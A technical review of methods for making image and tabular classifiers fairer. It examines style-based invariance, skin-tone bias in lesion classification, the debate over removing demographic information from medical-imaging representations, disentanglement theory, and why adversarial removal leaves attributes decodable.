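In the invented studio, the features PISCO keeps depend on what the edits change. The studio's features were the measured lightness of the hair, L, and a facial cue, F. Suppose an edit turns a man into a woman and also applies the brighter light that women received. It adds 2 to L and 1 to F, so the only linear combination that stays the same is L − 2F (or a multiple of it). PISCO would keep that combination, which Rule 2 uses to classify everyone correctly. If the edit changed only the face, L would stay the same. PISCO would then keep L, which Rule 1 uses, and no threshold on L classifies all four kinds of people correctly.

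Ngweta and colleagues removed the effects of four image alterations from features of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects and animals. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on unaltered images, with λ set to 1.

| Test images | Original features (%) | PISCO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 67.8 | 73.7 |
| Contrast changed | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| Saturation changed | 69.9 | 75.8 |
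| Blurred | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Unaltered | 87.3 | 87.0 |

These features came from a network trained with labels. Features from a contrastive network were already less sensitive to most of the alterations, and PISCO barely changed their accuracy at the same setting. Raising λ to 10 improved accuracy on rotated images from 62.0% to 69.7% but lowered it on unaltered ones from 82.8% to 80.8%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, PISCO trained on two artistic styles also raised accuracy by 4 points on each of two similar styles it had not been trained on.

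Another experiment resembled the blond-hair problem. The researchers altered images from half of the classes more often during training and images from the other half more often during testing, so the alteration became a misleading cue. PISCO improved accuracy for all four alterations, with the largest gain for rotation.

This is good evidence of robustness to nuisance attributes, but the experiments did not involve protected attributes or compare groups of people. Using PISCO for sex or skin tone would require images in which only that attribute had changed, and such edits are much harder to make than rotations.

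### Learning from pairs that share an attribute

Pairs of existing images can take the place of edits. GroupVAE, the method in *Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, is a variational autoencoder whose code has a content part and a style part. It trains on pairs of images that share either content or style. For a pair with the same style, the training loss includes

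γ · KL( q(z_s | x) ‖ q(z_s | x′) )

where z_s is the style part of the code, x and x′ are the two images, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when both images have the same distribution of style codes. Pairs with the same content receive the same treatment for the content part.

Training alternates between the two kinds of pair because, if every pair shared content, the network could satisfy the penalty by giving all images the same content code and storing everything in the style part. The researchers found a similar collapse in an earlier method, which averaged the content codes of matching images and did not constrain the style codes.

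To make predictions fairer, the GroupVAE researchers put protected attributes in the place of style and trained a small classifier on the rest of the code. They call the supervision weak because each training pair indicates only that two images match, not which value they share. But forming the pairs requires labels, and the researchers acknowledge that they need labels for the whole dataset. GroupVAE therefore loses the main practical advantage of the style approach.

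The table gives some of the CelebA results and, for comparison, those of FFVAE, a supervised method by Creager and colleagues. CNN is a plain network trained without a fairness method. The demographic parity gaps are in percentage points.

| Label | Result | CNN | FFVAE | GroupVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | accuracy (%) | 98.46 | 97.79 | 98.23 |
| | gap by sex | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| | gap by age | 93 | 4 | 2 |
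| Attractive | accuracy (%) | 79.90 | 97.75 | 97.88 |
| | gap by sex | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| | gap by heavy make-up | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The figures suggesting that GroupVAE removes almost all the disparity with little or no loss of accuracy are hard to believe. A gap of 95 points would mean that the plain network labelled at least 95% of one sex bald. If men appear in 42% of CelebA's test photographs, as they do in its training photographs, the network would have labelled at least 40% of the test photographs bald and still reached 98.46% accuracy. Since few of the people in CelebA are bald, the gap must measure something else or contain an error. The small gaps for FFVAE and GroupVAE are also weak evidence of fairness, because a classifier that labelled nobody bald would have high accuracy and no gap.

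The results for attractiveness are just as puzzling. FFVAE's accuracy is 97.75% here, whereas Park and colleagues obtained 62.7% with the same method on the same label. The appendix also states that the plain networks learned to predict heavy make-up. Unless that is a mistake, the comparison mixes two tasks.

On a version of dSprites with correlated factors, GroupVAE and the plain network both had gaps of 0.2 points, so there was almost nothing to improve. None of the three experiments measured error rates by group. GroupVAE is one of the few style–content methods with a published fairness test on faces, but that test provides little usable evidence.

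### Uneven accuracy across backgrounds

Even for nuisance attributes, better overall accuracy does not guarantee more even results. Chiu, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled the background colour of all 20,000 test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They sorted the images into eight background groups and measured how much accuracy varied between them:

spread = √( (1/C) Σ꜀ σ꜀² )

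Here C is the number of classes, and σ꜀ is the standard deviation of accuracy across backgrounds within class c, with larger groups counting for more.

Chiu and colleagues compared their own method, FlowAug, with four common ways of altering training images. Mixup blends two images, Cutout blanks out a patch, CutMix replaces a patch with one from another image, and AutoAugment applies a learned combination of edits. FlowAug uses a generative model that splits an image into a global code for style and a local code for content. It adds random noise to the global code, mixes the global codes of two images, or does both. The versions in the table also train on the original images. Accuracy is in per cent and spread in percentage points.

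| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 spread | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.16 | 2.24 | 78.52 | 12.24 |
| Mixup | 95.96 | 2.17 | 77.91 | 11.94 |
| Cutout | 95.94 | 1.91 | 78.21 | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.17 | 1.91 | 78.87 | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.82 | 2.11 | 78.57 | 11.74 |
| FlowAug, noise | 96.22 | 1.65 | 79.62 | 11.55 |
| FlowAug, noise and mixing | 96.53 | 1.66 | 79.99 | 11.78 |

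On CIFAR-10, all four common methods raised accuracy, but most of the spread remained. On CIFAR-100, CutMix raised both accuracy and spread. FlowAug reduced the spread by up to 26% on CIFAR-10 and up to 8% on CIFAR-100. Eight of the ten FlowAug versions tested had a smaller spread than every common method on CIFAR-10, but only five did on CIFAR-100.

When Chiu and colleagues instead mixed the local codes of different images, accuracy fell to 94.22% on CIFAR-10 and 74.05% on CIFAR-100, and both spreads grew. This supports the second premise because it suggests that the local code carries more of the information that determines the label.

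Chance may account for much of the measured spread. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 has only 100, divided among up to eight backgrounds. If the true accuracy were the same, p, for all eight backgrounds in a class with N test images, the expected variance would still be 7p(1 − p)/(N − 1). At the accuracies of ordinary training, this gives a spread of about 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, close to the measured 2.24 and 12.24. The expected spread shrinks as accuracy rises, so FlowAug's higher accuracy could explain part of its smaller spread.

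The study is about the backgrounds of objects and animals and does not measure fairness between groups of people, although its title includes the word "fairer".

### A direct test of demographic parity

In *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared style-based methods on images with protected attributes. One dataset, FairFace, contains 108,501 faces from seven racial groups. They trained classifiers on six groups to predict whether a person was at least 50 years old, tested them on the seventh, and treated sex as the protected attribute. Another dataset, YFCC100M-FDG, contains indoor and outdoor photographs from different periods. Its "protected attribute" is whether the photograph was taken in North America, so results on it reveal little about unfairness to people.

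DDG and MBDG are existing methods that train a classifier to make the same prediction when an image's style changes. Zhao and colleagues also tested both with an added penalty for departing from demographic parity. Their own method, FEDORA, uses separate codes for content, style and the protected attribute. It generates images with the same content but random style and protected-attribute codes, and trains the classifier to make the same prediction for them, with a penalty for departing from parity. In the table, a parity score of 1 is fair.

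| Method | FairFace parity | FairFace accuracy (%) | YFCC parity | YFCC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.51 | 93.08 | 0.80 | 68.83 |
| DDG | 0.49 | 92.74 | 0.75 | 82.54 |
| MBDG | 0.50 | 92.71 | 0.74 | 82.77 |
| DDG with parity penalty | 0.52 | 93.23 | 0.80 | 81.04 |
| MBDG with parity penalty | 0.53 | 92.48 | 0.77 | 81.61 |
| FEDORA | 0.70 | 93.42 | 0.92 | 83.12 |

A method can improve robustness without improving parity. On YFCC, DDG and MBDG raised accuracy on photographs from an unfamiliar period by about 14 points, but their parity scores were lower than with ordinary training. On FairFace, they improved neither accuracy nor parity. Scores varied considerably between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

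FEDORA did best on both datasets in the table, but it does not treat the protected attribute as style. It gives that attribute a separate code, learns the code from labels and penalises parity gaps directly. On FairFace, race distinguishes the training groups from the test group, so it takes the role of style. When the training data contained no Black faces, accuracy on them was 91.9% with ordinary training, 91.8% with DDG, 91.3% with MBDG and 93.9% with FEDORA. Style changes alone therefore did not improve accuracy for this group either.

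These results concern parity and accuracy, so they don't show whether predictions were equally accurate for men and women. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for fairness methods. It considers equalized odds, accuracy gaps and the risk for the worst-off group, and checks whether a method has made performance worse.

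### Skin tone in photographs of lesions

*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) notes that skin diseases look different on different skin tones. This makes skin tone hard to treat as style in a classifier that relies only on a lesion's appearance, even though the colour of the surrounding skin doesn't determine whether a mole is benign or malignant.

If a generator darkens skin from a lightness of 70 to 45 but leaves a lesion at 40, the contrast between them falls from 30 to 5 and the lesion's border almost disappears. If the generator darkens the lesion too, it changes a colour that doctors use in diagnosis. A realistic edit has to reproduce how the disease looks on dark skin, and a generator can learn that only from examples, which are scarce. The first premise might therefore hold for the underlying disease while the second fails for the photograph.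 The first premise can also fail if the disease is more common among people with a certain skin tone.

Measures of skin tone can also reflect the lesion itself. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) compared several measures on HAM, a collection of lesion images. Some measures covered a fairly narrow range, but those that included the contrast between lesion and skin varied much more. The study concludes that the lesion's pigment and contrast can dominate simpler measures of skin tone. Removing everything related to such a measure could therefore remove information about the lesion.

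Few public lesion datasets include skin-tone labels, so researchers often estimate them from pixel colours. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* compared four published estimation methods on the same dataset and found that their results disagreed strongly. *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (2022) checked an automatic method against human labels on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types. The method came within one type of the human label 60.6% of the time, compared with 33% to 50% for random guessing, depending on the mix of skin types. In another dataset, it assigned the darkest skin type to implausibly many people, perhaps because it mistook dim lighting for dark skin. A network trained to ignore these labels might learn to ignore lighting instead of skin tone.

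Researchers can also use skin tone without treating it as image style. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) measures skin tone as a continuous quantity, using only the skin outside the lesion, and weights each training image based on these measurements.

Others generate images of under-represented groups. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer Classification* (2026) reports that more than 70% of the images in ISIC, a widely used lesion collection, show light skin and fewer than 8% show dark skin. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator on the dark-skin images and used it to generate new ones with a given lesion type and skin tone. Adding these to the training data helped a network outline lesions more accurately in real photographs. *DermDiff* (2025) reports that a disease classifier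 trained on real and generated images together performed better for under-represented groups.

These gains support supplying examples that the data lack, one of the main attractions of the style approach. They do not show that skin tone can be separated from the lesion, because the ISIC generator was trained on real lesions on dark skin. It took lesion type and skin tone as joint inputs, so it could reproduce how the two appear together.

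## The view that removing demographic information is the wrong goal

In photographs of skin, signs of disease can overlap with signs of skin tone. Parikh and colleagues argue that such overlaps make removing demographic information the wrong goal. When a disease is more common or looks different in one group, the features that identify the disease also help identify the group. Erasing everything that reveals the group therefore erases some of the information the classifier needs to identify the disease.

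*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the point with breast cancer. An accurate classifier detects the disease far more often in women than in men, so its predictions give some information about a patient's sex. If the representation contained no information about sex, the classifier would have to give men and women positive results equally often.

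The more labels a network predicts correctly, the more its predictions reveal about a patient's demographic group. Suppose ten unrelated conditions each affect 40% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size. Someone who knows whether a patient has one particular condition can guess the patient's group correctly 60% of the time, and knowing about all ten raises this to about 76%. Petersen and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with random base rates. They add that organs differ in size and shape with age and sex, so even a perfect outline of an organ can reveal information about the patient's age and sex.

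### Differences in severity

Class-conditional invariance allows groups to have different base rates, because it compares only people with the same true label. Parikh and colleagues object that one label can cover very different cases. Suppose that among 100 sick patients in group 1, 80 have mild disease and 20 have severe disease, and that these numbers are reversed in group 2. A code that recorded severity would then give information about group membership among the sick, which would violate class-conditional invariance.

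The network could meet the requirement by giving 50 patients in each group the code for severe disease. But then at least 30 mild cases in group 1 would get the severe code, and at least 30 severe cases in group 2 would get the mild one. Two equally ill patients could get different codes because they belonged to different groups. The network could instead leave severity out of the code. That would treat the groups alike, but doctors could no longer use the scores to see the most urgent patients first.

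Petersen and colleagues describe a similar problem with image quality. Breast or fat tissue can obscure part of a scan, and a good model should be less certain about obscured scans. If these scans are more common in one group, class-conditional invariance still requires sick patients in both groups to have the same distribution of scores.

### Changes in base rates

When only the base rates change, class-conditional invariance still holds, but marginal invariance generally does not. Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. With marginal alignment, the demographic parity gap grew from 2 to 19 points. With class-conditional alignment, the equalized-odds gap stayed small, going from 5 to 3 points, although the parity gap grew from 1 to 32. The same kind of change occurs when engineers train a model on balanced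 data and then deploy it on ordinary patients.

The guarantee assumes that sick people in each group look the same as before. Parikh and colleagues name updated diagnostic criteria as one possible cause of a change in base rates, but new criteria would probably also change which patients count as sick, so class-conditional invariance might no longer hold. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), their source for the result, also proposes adapting by estimating each group's new base rate and then choosing new thresholds.

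### Invariant representations and indifferent models

Much of the worry about encoded race or sex is that a model will treat similar patients differently. Petersen and colleagues point out that this concerns how the model responds to an individual patient, whereas invariance concerns the distribution of codes across a whole dataset. A model whose predictions would stay the same if only a patient's sex changed can still give women more positive results if more women have the disease. A marginally invariant representation, whose codes have the same distribution for women and men, prevents this difference, but the encoder may have to treat similar patients differently to equalise the groups.

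Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues observed this kind of unequal treatment in CelebA classifiers (*Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, 2022). They penalised the demographic parity gap during training for 72 combinations of label and protected attribute. In 71 of them, stronger penalties tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict from the representation. When the label was attractiveness, a linear classifier eventually recovered sex with 98% accuracy. The networks had learned to recognise sex and compensate for it, so some people would have received a positive prediction if they had looked like the other sex.

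Parikh and colleagues cite this study in support of their argument, but the evidence is indirect. The penalty applied to the network's predictions and left the network free to encode sex, which fair representation learning methods try to prevent. Lohaus and colleagues do not expect their findings to carry over to those methods.

Petersen and colleagues even see a possible benefit in encoding demographic information. A network that learns its own description of sex or ethnicity might capture only the aspects that matter for the diagnosis, and on a continuous scale, which could suit mixed-race or nonbinary patients better than fixed categories. They call this an idealised view, and whether networks learn such descriptions in practice is an open question.

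### Experiments on tabular data

To test the argument, Parikh and colleagues needed a method that actually removes demographic information, so they chose *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021). Every step of its encoder is reversible, so one can calculate how likely each code is in each group. If Δ is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of codes, no classifier can guess group membership from the codes with a balanced accuracy above (1 + Δ)/2.

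Parikh and colleagues did 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets, varying the penalty strength, network size, input features and random seed. They either left the base rates unchanged, equalised them, or removed 50% or 75% of the positive cases from the group that had fewer. The table shows the results for the strongest penalty with 50% removed. Each cell gives the values for ordinary training, marginal alignment and class-conditional alignment, in that order.

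| Dataset (protected attribute) | Equalized-odds gap (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income (sex) | 28 → 40 → 8 | 0.89 → 0.79 → 0.86 |
| Dutch census (sex) | 5 → 31 → 3 | 0.90 → 0.71 → 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime (racial composition) | 20 → 28 → 28 | 0.85 → 0.67 → 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit (sex) | 8 → 14 → 1 | 0.75 → 0.68 → 0.75 |
| COMPAS (race) | 15 → 11 → 4 | 0.71 → 0.64 → 0.69 |

The clearest example is the Dutch data, where the task is to predict who has a high-level job. After the removal, 20% of the women and 62% of the men in the training data had such jobs. Compared with ordinary training, marginal alignment cut the parity gap from 30 points to 1 but raised the equalized-odds gap from 5 to 31. The encoder made the representations of men and women similar overall by making them differ among people with similar jobs. The AUC for decoding sex fell from 0.77 to 0.52 overall, which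 is close to chance, but rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79, among people with the same job level.

The other datasets support the argument less strongly. On COMPAS, marginal alignment narrowed the equalized-odds gap. The results also depend on the threshold, which Parikh and colleagues chose to maximise the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. With a standard threshold of 0.5, marginal alignment widened the gap on the Dutch data but narrowed it on the other four datasets. The researchers report that on three of those four, the classifier made few positive predictions at that threshold, which shrinks any gap. The loss of AUC, 0.07 to 0.19, is a more robust finding because it does not depend on the threshold.

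The good results for class-conditional alignment are also uncertain, because the results for each random seed in the paper's appendix do not match the averages in the main results. On Adult, for instance, the equalized-odds gaps for the three seeds are between 41 and 48 points, but the reported average is 8.

### Experiments on chest X-rays

Parikh and colleagues also trained networks to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly in CheXpert images, in 60 runs with sex as the protected attribute. They removed half of the positive images of women from both the training and the test data. The gaps in the next table are in percentage points, except for the calibration gap. For that gap, they calculated the constant they would have to add to each sex's scores, on the log-odds scale, to make those scores correct on average, then took the difference between the two constants.

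| Label and training | AUC | Decodability of sex (AUC) | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, ordinary | 0.84 | 0.98 | 15 | 10 | 0.09 |
| Edema, marginal | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Edema, class-conditional | 0.83 | 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 0.58 |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 0.85 | 0.98 | 13 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Cardiomegaly, marginal | 0.84 | 0.64 | 1 | 5 | 0.96 |
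| Cardiomegaly, class-conditional | 0.84 | 0.62 | 4 | 1 | 0.74 |

Marginal alignment roughly halved the equalized-odds gap here, instead of widening it as it did on the Dutch data, and AUC barely fell. Class-conditional alignment did even better.

With marginal alignment, a medium penalty worked better than the strongest one. The equalized-odds gap was 2 points for edema and 1 for cardiomegaly at the medium setting, compared with 5 for both at the strongest. The parity gaps for edema may explain this. Edema was more common among the men in the test data, so a classifier with equal error rates should give men somewhat more positive results. Class-conditional alignment, which came close to equal error rates, had a parity gap of about 5 points. By that standard, the 15-point gap under ordinary training was too large and the 1-point gap under the strongest marginal alignment was too small, while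 the 7-point gap at the medium setting was near the right level.

The main drawback was poorer calibration. With the strongest marginal alignment, the scores overestimated women's risk of edema by about 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by about 3. The average score was therefore nearly the same for both sexes, although 20.5% of women's images and 30.9% of men's showed edema.

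However, the researchers had created this difference themselves. Calculating backwards from the test data gives edema rates before the removal of about 34% in images of women and 31% in images of men. For cardiomegaly, both original rates were about 16%. The experiment shows what would happen if base rates differed, but in the original data marginal invariance would have conflicted much less with accurate diagnosis.

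### Why incomplete removal might help

Many earlier studies found that trying to remove demographic information made predictions fairer. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the methods in those studies failed to remove it and instead acted as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces a network's reliance on unnecessary details.

Their own tests of adversarial training fit this explanation. With DANN, sex could still be decoded from the edema representation with an AUC of 0.95, yet the equalized-odds gap was only 3 points, compared with 10 for ordinary training. The classifier's AUC for edema stayed at 0.84. In a smaller study of 51 settings, Obliviator removed sex more thoroughly, bringing decodability down to chance, but it lowered the AUC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75. Another method appeared to work when the researchers tested it with a linear classifier, but nonlinear classifiers could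 still recover sex with an AUC of 0.83 or more.

The linear erasure experiment by Askari and Golnari complicates the explanation. Askari and Golnari measured how often classifiers using two pretrained networks called sick patients healthy. After erasure, even a nonlinear classifier could recover little information about age from BiomedCLIP (its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.56), and the gap in missed diagnoses between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 17 to 5 points. More information about age remained in RAD-DINO (the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.69), and the gap fell only from 14 to 10 points. The more thorough removal went with the larger improvement, but diagnostic AUC dropped by about 0.02. This is weak evidence because the experiment used only two networks and three seeds. For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap also changed direction instead of disappearing.

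### When an encoded attribute is a shortcut

The strongest reply to Parikh and colleagues is that ordinary networks often encode more demographic information than the task requires, and use it. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. When a logistic regression could predict age more accurately from a model's representation, the model tended to have a larger gap between age groups in how often it called sick patients healthy (correlation 0.82). Correlations for other labels and attributes ranged from 0.59 to 0.81. Models that encoded less demographic information were also fairer, on average, on X-rays from elsewhere.

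DANN did best on those outside images. But it left sex highly decodable in Parikh and colleagues' experiments, so its success is stronger support for reducing demographic information than for eliminating it. Yang and colleagues also accept part of the case against removal. Among their models for predicting "no finding", the fairer ones tended to have larger calibration gaps, and they would not remove all reliance on sex where it directly affects a disease, as in breast cancer.

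A correlation across models cannot show that encoding causes the gaps. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) came closer by deliberately varying the amount of encoding. They gave a network that detects pleural effusion a second task, predicting age, and adjusted its training so that the shared representation held more or less information about age. They trained 125 models this way on each of three versions of a chest X-ray dataset.

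In the original data, where patients with effusion were about three years older on average, models that encoded age more strongly were slightly less fair (a rank correlation of 0.22). When the researchers increased the age difference to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation disappeared. Models that encoded age equally well could differ greatly in fairness. Performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced data and by 47% in the biased data.

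Brown and colleagues found the same sign of a shortcut for race in a cardiomegaly classifier, and some of their models were fairer than the original and no less accurate. By contrast, an acne classifier encoded age strongly and performed worse for older patients, but changing the encoding had no consistent effect on fairness. These results support both Yang and colleagues' argument that encoding demographic information can do harm and Parikh and colleagues' argument that the strength of the encoding alone does not show whether it does.

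### Is lost calibration always a cost?

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) questions one of the main objections to class-conditional invariance. It studies classifiers that detect a collapsed lung partly from the presence of a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. If most patients with drains in the training data have a collapsed lung, a score calibrated for this group has to be higher for anyone with a drain, so calibration by group preserves the shortcut.

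They therefore recalibrated the scores as if a collapsed lung were equally common with and without a drain. Without any change to the representation, AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on images where the drain was misleading and fell from nearly 1 to 0.73 on images where it was a helpful clue. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

This reasoning applies to demographic groups only if the difference in base rates is an artifact of the data. If men really have a disease more often, a doctor has good reason to want the score to reflect that. In Parikh and colleagues' CheXpert experiment, the difference came from deleting images, so the calibration lost through alignment was to artificial rates.

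### Milder constraints and concessions

Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer marginal invariance to class-conditional invariance, and advise against marginal invariance unless base rates are nearly equal. They also tried constraining only the final score instead of the whole representation. On the Dutch data, making the scores marginally invariant lowered AUC to 0.81, while making the whole representation marginally invariant lowered it to 0.71. The marginally invariant scores still had an equalized-odds gap of 26 points. Making the scores class-conditionally invariant reduced the gap to 2 points, with an AUC of 0.88. Matching only the groups' average scores within each class did not narrow the gap.

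They accept that invariance can help in some settings, such as adapting a model to a new hospital that has no labelled images. Their models were only approximately invariant, they simulated the differences in base rates, and they studied only classification. They acknowledge that every ordinarily trained model in their experiments encoded more demographic information than accurate prediction required. They advise reducing this information to the lowest level that keeps predictions accurate, robust and fair, but they offer no procedure for finding that level.

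## Whether a protected attribute can be separated from the rest of an image

Parikh and colleagues advise reducing demographic information to a chosen level, which is possible only if a network can separate that information from the rest of the image. Methods that discard, vary or erase a protected attribute all depend on this separation. Mathematical results establish what a network can learn about separate factors from images alone, and experiments measure how much of an attribute remains after an attempt to remove it.

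### Many codes that fit the images equally well

Suppose that two independent factors produce every photograph, hair lightness H and skin tone T, and that each follows a standard normal distribution. A disentangled code stores H in one entry and T in the other. Now rotate that code by 45 degrees:

U = (H + T)/√2 and V = (H − T)/√2

U and V each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, which for these normal variables means they are independent. The pair (U, V) therefore has the same distribution as (H, T). It also contains the same information, because H = (U + V)/√2 and T = (U − V)/√2. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same photographs from (U, V) as the original decoder does from (H, T).

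Someone who has only the photographs cannot tell which code is disentangled, yet the two codes have very different consequences for fairness. In the rotated code, changing skin tone alone alters both entries. Deleting V leaves U, which still accounts for half of the variance in skin tone but only half of the variance in hair lightness. Rotating by almost any other angle would also give a mixed code, so there are infinitely many mixed codes.

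Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent continuous factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every factor (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). The factors need not be normal, because one can convert each to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the resulting vector, and convert back.

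The theorem applies when any process could have generated the images. Real images have more structure than that, and a network's design can favour some codes over others. Träuble and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a VAE does not treat all rotations alike but tends towards directions like those found by principal component analysis, along which the data vary most. Nothing guarantees that these directions correspond to sex or skin tone. Separating a protected attribute therefore requires assumptions about the model, so that training settles on one code, and about the data, so that this code is one that separates the attribute.

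If *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* succeeds without labels, it must therefore also do so by restricting the generating process or the data. Its value for fairness depends on whether photographs of people meet those restrictions.

Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed and the penalty strength affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They also found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels, so an engineer with unlabelled photographs might train a good model without being able to recognise it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that which models count as disentangled can depend on the score used.

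### Correlation favours mixed codes

When factors are independent, the disentangled code and the mixed ones fit equally well. When factors are correlated, a mixed code fits better. Suppose that lighter hair tends to go with lighter skin, with a correlation of 0.8. The variance of H + T is then 3.6 and that of H − T is 0.4, so

U = (H + T)/√3.6 and V = (H − T)/√0.4

are independent standard normal variables. They match a VAE's usual reference distribution exactly, but H and T do not. The mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51 per photograph. A generator that drew H and T independently would also produce too many people with light hair and dark skin. Träuble and colleagues proved the general version: if the factors are correlated and the reference distribution has independent entries, only an entangled model can fit the data perfectly.

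They then tested whether the extra penalties in β-VAE, FactorVAE and four similar methods could overcome this. They made pairs of factors correlated in synthetic images and in pictures of a robot arm, by drawing the values c₁ and c₂ with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts both factors on the same scale. A σ of 0.2 means that values typically stray from a straight line by about a fifth of their range, so a lower σ means a stronger correlation.

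To measure mixing, the researchers calculated how important each entry of the code was for predicting each factor. They then ignored links below a threshold, which they raised until the two factors were no longer connected through shared entries. A higher score means more mixing. Each figure in the table is an average over 180 models.

| Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
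|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Two joints of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Mixing increased with correlation in all three datasets, but by much less in dSprites and the robot arm pictures than in Shapes3D. In the Shapes3D model with the best overall disentanglement score at σ = 0.2, one entry both enlarged the object and turned the view, and another covered the small deviations from that pattern. These entries correspond to U and V. The model's overall score was good because it separated the other factors well, even though it failed to separate size from view, the one failure that would matter if size were a protected attribute.

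### Repair with labels or paired images

A code that mixes factors can still contain the information needed to separate them. Träuble and colleagues found that the same model could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. They therefore used a few labelled images to locate the two mixed entries, fitted a linear regression from those entries to the true factors, and replaced the entries with the regression's predictions.

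With 100 labelled images, the linear correction lowered the mixing score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000, the scores were 0.15 and 0.10. The small difference is encouraging because few photograph collections have complete labels for protected attributes. But the linear correction fails when the mixture extends beyond two entries or when a factor has no natural order, as with categories of race. A nonlinear correction can help in these cases.

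Träuble and colleagues also trained models on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, without indicating which one. For each pair, the method averages the entries that differ least between the two images' codes, which forces the network to record the change in the remaining entries. On Shapes3D, these models often achieved a perfect disentanglement score no matter how strongly size and angle were correlated, and some had no measurable unfairness. A video of a moving robot arm can supply such pairs, but the researchers note that changing only an attribute such as sex or race in a person may be impossible.

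Even full labels have a limit, which *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out: a network cannot store correlated factors in independent parts of a code. If one part Z_Y determines the label Y and another part Z_A determines the protected attribute A, their mutual information must satisfy

I(Z_Y; Z_A) ≥ I(Y; A)

For blond hair and sex in CelebA's training set, the right-hand side is about 0.08 bits, and identifying a person's sex takes about 0.98 bits. An ideal hair-colour code would therefore still contain about 9% of the information about sex. This would not make a simple guess of a person's sex more accurate, because women outnumber men both among people with blond hair and among people without it.

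Penalising all dependence between the parts pushes that dependence below this minimum and so reduces accuracy. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* instead recommends conditional independence, which requires the parts to be independent only among images that share an attribute's value. In its experiments, codes trained this way were more robust to changes in the correlation.

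### Why an adversary's failure proves little

A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from a frozen representation. Many removal methods already include a classifier with the same task, called the adversary, but its failure is poor evidence that the attribute has been removed, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns.

Suppose an encoder stores sex as +1 for women and −1 for men. Once the adversary learns this, the encoder can swap the signs, and the adversary will be wrong until it adjusts. If the swaps continue, the adversary's accuracy may hover around 50% even though the code always reveals sex perfectly. A probe trained after the encoder has stopped changing would easily predict sex from the code.

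Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, observed this gap in networks that classified tweets. In one test, the network classified sentiment as positive or negative, and the protected attribute was the writer's race, estimated from location and wording. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had not seen. When the task was to detect whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier predicted race with 63.1% accuracy. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries reduced the leakage, but none eliminated it.

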